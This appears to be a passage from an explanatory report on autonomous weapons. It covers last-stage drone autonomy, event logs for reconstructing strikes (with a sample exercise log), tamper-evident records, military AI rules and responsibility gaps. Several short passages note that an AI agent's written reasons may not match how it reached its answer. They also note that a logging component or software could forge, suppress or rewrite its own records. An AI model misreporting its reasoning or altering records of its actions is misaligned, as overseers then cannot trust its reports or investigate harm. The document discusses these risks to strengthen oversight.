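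The best-known Ukrainian example is Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, in which quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. According to Tan, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. However, the drones' onboard software could also identify and prioritise targets, so it may have done more than steer.

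Last-stage autonomy is a much simpler task for software than an open-ended search. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target, at 25 metres per second, flies alone for 20 seconds. Its software mainly has to recognise the same object from one image to the next, whereas in a search it has to identify every object. Where targets are rare, most alerts can be false, and a drone that attacked whatever it flagged would then usually hit the wrong thing. A last-stage tracker can also fail, for instance by switching to a passing car, and without a link nobody can abort the attack.

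There is one report of Ukrainian drones conducting an open-ended search. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim that ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their own link around mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The evidence isn't strong, because the claim comes from a single source, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv hasn't confirmed it.

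Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The article adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Spiderweb unless the ban has exceptions. Tan also describes Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly choose its own targets, but the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source.

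All these reports concern aircraft. According to RAND, autonomy in ground robots was still largely limited in April 2026 to specific tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine has deliberately limited autonomy in ground robots because civilians remain in contested areas.

Last-stage autonomy would be riskier on the ground than in the air because ground robots are slower. At 10 miles per hour, a UGV carrying explosives would need nearly two minutes to cover the last 500 metres. A family could come out of a cellar in that time, and the operator would have no way to stop the robot.

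## What records are needed to reconstruct a strike and assign responsibility?

To reconstruct a strike, investigators need matching records from the robot, the headquarters software and the weapon. Together these make up an event log, a time-stamped record of what the machines reported and did and what people decided. It should answer six questions:

- What did the sensors see?
- What did the software infer?
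- Which versions of the software, models and settings were running?
- What did the operator's screen show?
- Who approved what, when, and under whose authority?
- What did the weapon do?

A detailed public list of what to log comes from *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a report by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. The report contains 565 questions, based on hundreds of documents for and against autonomous weapons, that buyers can turn into contract requirements. The questions on mission logs cover every object the system sensed, every command it received, the names of the accountable operator and commander, the algorithm versions and their training data, and every lost connection. Another is whether people without technical training could understand the log, which matters because lawyers and commanders may have to rely on it.

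The list of log fields doesn't explicitly include what the operator's screen displayed. This is a serious omission, because it would be unfair to blame an operator for ignoring information that the screen never showed.

### A sample event log

Suppose a ground robot takes part in an exercise on a training range. The target is an empty remote-controlled vehicle, two soldiers play civilians, and the weapon is simulated. Captain Ortiz has authorised Sergeant Hale to approve attacks on armoured vehicles in one area until noon.

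| Time and recorder | Entry | Question it answers | Lost if the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02, robot | Detector 4.2 labels an object an armoured vehicle (84%); the robot sends an image and a position | What did the sensors see, and which version was running? | Whether the label fitted the image, and which model produced it |
| 10:14:08, headquarters | Software merges the report with a drone's and keeps both originals | What did the software infer? | Whether two sensors really agreed |
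| 10:14:12, tablet | Hale's screen displays the cropped image, the label and a map | What did the screen show? | Whether Hale could have noticed a mistake |
| 10:14:41, robot | The camera detects two people beside the vehicle; the robot sends a warning | What did the sensors see? | Whether the scene changed before the shot |
| 10:14:42, tablet | Hale approves one shot under Ortiz's order, valid for 30 seconds | Who approved what, when, and under whose authority? | Whether anyone authorised the shot |
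| 10:14:44, tablet | The warning about the two people appears | What did the screen show? | Whether Hale had a chance to abort |
| 10:14:50, weapon simulator | The simulator accepts the order and registers a shot | What did the weapon do? | Whether the weapon followed the approval |
| 10:15:10, headquarters | An analyst judges that the shot would have hit the vehicle and both people | What did the weapon do? | What harm the shot would have caused |

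Hale approved the attack two seconds before the warning appeared, but still had six seconds to abort after it did. Investigators would also want to know why the warning took three seconds to reach the tablet.

If the robot's clock was two seconds slow, the camera actually detected the people at 10:14:43, after the approval, and the warning arrived a second later. Even an instant warning would have come too late to affect the approval, so investigators who trusted the clock would wrongly blame the network delay. If the weapon's and tablet's clocks differed by up to two seconds, the time available to abort could be anywhere from four to eight seconds.

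Software can record the order of events without relying on clocks. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, links each decision to any earlier decisions it depended on. If Hale's approval listed every report the tablet had received by then, a list without the warning would show that the approval came before the warning reached the tablet.

Each entry also needs the time of the original observation. In the drone and UGV simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, the software stamped each confirmed threat with the time it created the record. Camera evidence up to about two seconds old therefore counted as new and stayed valid for a full ten seconds.

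### How to make the records trustworthy

Every machine should set its clock to a common source before a mission and log any later correction. Many systems get the time from GPS, so jamming can leave a robot relying on its own clock. If that clock runs fast or slow by 20 parts per million, which is typical of cheap quartz, it will drift by two seconds in about 28 hours, and a scout may have to stay out longer than that.

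Software can reveal alterations to a log by including in each entry a hash, or fingerprint, of the previous one. If someone changes Hale's approval, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the next entry. However, someone who controls the whole log could delete it or build a new chain. To guard against this, *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, periodically signs the latest fingerprint or stores it with a separate trusted service. An intruder could still remove entries made since the last fingerprint was signed or stored, so a high-risk system may need to sign or store one after every important action.

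Digital signatures link each entry to a particular device. In PeerReview, an older method that *AUDITA* (2026) extends to groups of AI agents, computers sign all their messages and witnesses audit the logs. These records can prove that a faulty computer sent a message and clear a correct computer of a false accusation. For example, a signed receipt from the tablet would settle a dispute about whether the warning arrived. Signatures only help if someone manages the keys and watches for misuse, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) observes of existing software-signing systems.

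The software should also be unable to alter the log of its own actions. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for governing automated cyber defence, recommends a one-way channel for high-impact systems, so that the software can add evidence to a store but can't rewrite it.

These measures protect an entry after a machine writes it, but they don't make it true. A robot that has its position wrong will still sign the entry. A log of approvals doesn't show whether the weapon acted within them, so the weapon needs its own record. The measures also don't help if events were never recorded, as with user activity in the early version of NGC2.

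### Lost, bulky and secret records

A loitering munition destroys its onboard log when it works as intended, and the enemy may destroy or capture a scout. Investigators then have only what the machine sent before it was lost.

Text takes much less time to send than video. The eight sample entries might total four kilobytes, which a one-megabit-per-second radio link carries in about 0.03 seconds. Four hours of video at five megabits per second comes to nine gigabytes and would take 20 hours over the same link. The robot could send a fingerprint of each image immediately and keep the image itself for later. If the robot survives, investigators can use the fingerprints to check whether anyone has altered the images. The fingerprints are almost useless without the robot's copies, because nobody can rebuild an image from its fingerprint.

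Storage is less of a problem at headquarters. Ten robots filming for 12 hours a day would produce about 100 terabytes a year, which is affordable, though 1,000 robots would produce 100 times as much. An army could save space by keeping only the video from around the time of each nomination, but it would lose footage of anything the detector missed. Stumborg and colleagues also ask whether armies keep logs until the time limit for prosecuting any possible crime has passed. Many countries have no time limit for war crimes, so armies may have to keep some logs permanently.

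Logs contain sensitive locations and sources, so *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting protected fields, restricting access by role and keeping only the evidence an investigation needs. The last recommendation is hard to follow because nobody knows in advance what an investigation will need. Secrecy can also keep findings from the public. Nearly eight months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not published its investigation.

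Some records may belong to a vendor. Wei and Shu warn that if a model's behaviour is visible only through the vendor's documents and interfaces, the military may be unable to work out why it changed or withheld an output. They want a state-owned log of the model, its version, the prompts, the rules it triggered, human interventions and the outcome.

### Why a complete log may not explain a label

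Suppose the object at 10:14:02 had been a tractor. If the log included the image, the model's weights and settings, and any random choices the software made, engineers could rerun the detector and get the same 84% score. *AUDITA* records a random seed and a fingerprint of the model, which would help them do this. But the rerun would only reproduce the mistake, not explain it, because the score comes from millions of small calculations, none of which corresponds to a reason such as "it has a gun barrel".

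Engineers can test what caused the detector's score by altering the image. If covering the tractor's front loader lowers the score to 30%, the loader probably mattered. This is useful evidence, but the patch also makes the image unusual, and the detector may be reacting to that.

Older automatic weapons can be easier to investigate. According to *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare* (Ling, 2024), the Aegis air-defence system, when fully automatic, uses a simple test of whether an aircraft is sending a civilian identification signal. Investigators can compare that test with the log. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Navy personnel gave conflicting information, but the Aegis records showed that the airliner was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency.

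Even those records couldn't show why the crew misidentified the plane. Investigators could at least question the crew, which they can't do with an image detector. They could question an AI agent built on a language model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log such agents' reasoning. However, the reasons an agent writes may not match the process that produced its answer.

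A detector's test and approval records are often more useful for assigning responsibility than an account of its inner workings. If records showed that version 4.2 mislabelled 15% of tractors in tests and that an official approved it for use in farmland, investigators would know which decision to examine, even if nobody could explain why the detector made a particular error.

### What NATO and national rules ask for

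NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles. Under "explainability and traceability", members commit to making AI applications "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, with checks by NATO or individual countries. Another requires clear human responsibility. NATO's plan for autonomous systems applies the same principles to systems that use AI.

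NATO's traceability principle doesn't specify which events to log, how accurately to log them or how long to keep the records. Two allies could both comply and still be unable to combine their records after a joint strike. In 2022 NATO set up a review board to help put its principles into practice, and it would be valuable for the board to define a minimum log for all allies to keep.

In the United States, DoD Directive 3000.09 requires the technologies and data sources in autonomous weapons to be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by the relevant personnel. Scharre notes that this wording was new in 2023 and that deep neural networks often have problems with transparency and explainability. A robot that uses a neural network and keeps a good log could be fully auditable but only partly explainable. Because the directive uses the word "appropriate", officials must decide whether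 that is enough. The Senate's draft defence bill is more specific and would require a system to record how it selected its targets.

Every major part of Britain's defence ministry has now appointed the senior officer that JSP 936 requires, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The rules also apply to AI systems that the ministry acquires from outside, according to *Defence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament by the defence minister Pollard.

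Australia's defence policy is particularly concrete. It requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and a written record each time that accountability is delegated or transferred. It also requires the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. Saving the image and the model version could satisfy a narrow reading of that rule, but no log could satisfy it if "traceable" means that someone can explain every label the model assigns.

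### Mission plans as machine-checked legal records

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system controlling a vehicle's actions also record them. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs some paragraphs with rules that a computer can check. An officer approves the plan by signing it cryptographically, which attaches it to the vehicle's entry in a legal register. Before each action, software or a dedicated chip permits it, refuses it or refers it to a named person, and records the result.

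In their fictional example, an uncrewed rescue aircraft searches mountains with four rules on board and two at headquarters. When the radio link drops, the aircraft's chip still blocks manoeuvres outside the plan, and the aircraft sends its records once it reconnects. For certain attacks, a plan could require separate permissions from a commander and a legal officer. In the sample engagement, such a system would tie Hale's approval to the exact version of Ortiz's order and prevent any approval after noon.

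The proposal works best for rules such as times and boundaries. A computer can't reliably check whether civilian harm would be excessive, so Blycha and colleagues leave that judgement to the commander and the legal officer. The record would prove that the two officers approved an attack, but it would be little evidence of how well they had considered it. It could also make a mistake look official. If a planner mistyped a boundary, every attack inside the wrong area would have a valid signature and a legal record.

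The design's security work is also unfinished. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs a formal specification and a threat model, which describes the attacks a system should withstand. They list several dangers the threat model must cover, including that the component producing the records could forge or suppress them. The signed copies and separate storage described earlier would reduce that risk, but it is too early to claim that the design prevents it.

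The system has no performance results yet. A simulation comparing the harm AI agents cause with and without it was still running in November 2026, and Blycha and colleagues have left the system's application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. An army could adopt the most useful part, a signed link from each approval to the order that authorised it, without building a national legal register.

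### Who is responsible for what?

Suppose the shot in the sample log had been real and had killed two civilians. The log would raise different questions about each party.

| Party | Main duty | What the log suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Commander (Ortiz) | Set lawful limits and take precautions | Ortiz may have allowed approvals to last too long for an area where people could appear |
| Operator (Hale) | Approve with care and abort if the scene changes | Hale had no warning before the approval, but six seconds to abort afterwards |
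| Developer | Design and test the software properly | The software didn't suspend the approval when the robot detected people |
| Vendor | Deliver what the contract requires and disclose known faults | Investigators need test results and the update history |
| State | Investigate, and answer for violations by its forces | The state can't pass its responsibility to any of the others |

Most of these duties exist without new law on AI. DoD (2023) requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Under Instruction 8430.01, developers remain accountable for code that AI writes for them. Vendors have contractual duties. Wei and Shu stress that the state remains legally accountable for military action even when it relies on commercial suppliers.

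*SecODD* suggests dividing responsibility after an incident by identifying which safeguard failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure. The organisation using the system is responsible for bad logging or unchecked updates, the vendor for an unsafe model update, and the infrastructure provider for evidence that never arrived. The proposal concerns cyber defence, but it suits a kill chain well because it allows for more than one party to be at fault. In the sample engagement, Hale, Ortiz and the developer could each have failed in a different way.

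### Does autonomy leave nobody answerable?

Critics argue that autonomous weapons can create a responsibility gap. Suppose a robot chooses its own target and kills a farmer because its detector reacts to an unusual shadow. The commander didn't intend the death, no operator approved it, and the developer couldn't have predicted that particular error. Since a robot can't be guilty, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

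Blycha and colleagues describe a related "legal attribution gap" for AI agents in general. Technical systems can confirm that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. Missing records are largely the cause, so better registers and logs could close much of the gap.

They also offer a good reply to the claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In negligence law, the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but its precise cause doesn't. People know that detectors make strange mistakes, so they can foresee the danger even if they can't predict the specific error. A commander who sends an armed robot to hunt for people in farmland can't excuse the farmer's death by saying that nobody predicted the shadow. A developer who didn't test for shadows may also have been careless, even if this particular shadow was a surprise.

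This reply mostly rebuts the claim that autonomy leaves nobody answerable. It is weaker in criminal law, where carelessness may not be enough to prove a war crime. Five people could each make a small mistake that isn't a crime, and the mistakes together could cause a death. This can also happen in wars without robots, but autonomy could make it more common by spreading one decision across more people and more time.

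Civil claims may not provide a remedy either. US law generally bars damages claims against the government over combat activities, and contractors can often raise a related defence. The state may still owe reparation under international law, but that claim is between states, so the farmer's family may receive nothing.

Naming a responsible person before the mission would make it easier to assign responsibility after a strike. Stumborg and colleagues want a human to be legally accountable for a system at every moment, and each transfer of control to be recorded. But the named officer must also have the information and power to stop the system, or the rule would only identify someone to punish without making the robot safer.

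### Who contributed to the strike?

Ling instead argues that modern strikes depend on a huge network of sensors, databases, companies and agencies, which Ling calls the "Kill Cloud". Its size, secrecy and unclear legal status make it hard to oversee, and Ling asks whether AI will make some war crimes impossible to investigate. The argument draws on Ling's years as a technical sergeant in the US Air Force's drone surveillance programme. Ling left the military in 2012, so the warning about current AI systems is based on public documents rather than direct experience.

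If 12 separately run systems contribute to a strike, and investigators have an independent 90% chance of getting usable records from each, they have only a 28% chance of getting usable records from all 12. The missing record could be the one that shows the mistake. Even a complete set may be hard to use if the systems name the same object differently or an investigator isn't cleared to see a source.

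A digital network can record far more about a strike than soldiers passing targets by voice radio can. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, every vehicle task carried a chain of references back through the mission and the supervisor's approval to the original sensor reports. Even in a large network, investigators can follow such a chain back from the shot to find every contributor. But if each system keeps its own log and nobody links the logs, it will be unclear who was involved.

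*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the job of keeping records consistent across several agents and organisations to whoever runs the software that coordinates them. In a military network, that may be a contractor, which would then hold evidence about its own mistakes. The army should therefore keep a separate copy that the contractor can't change.
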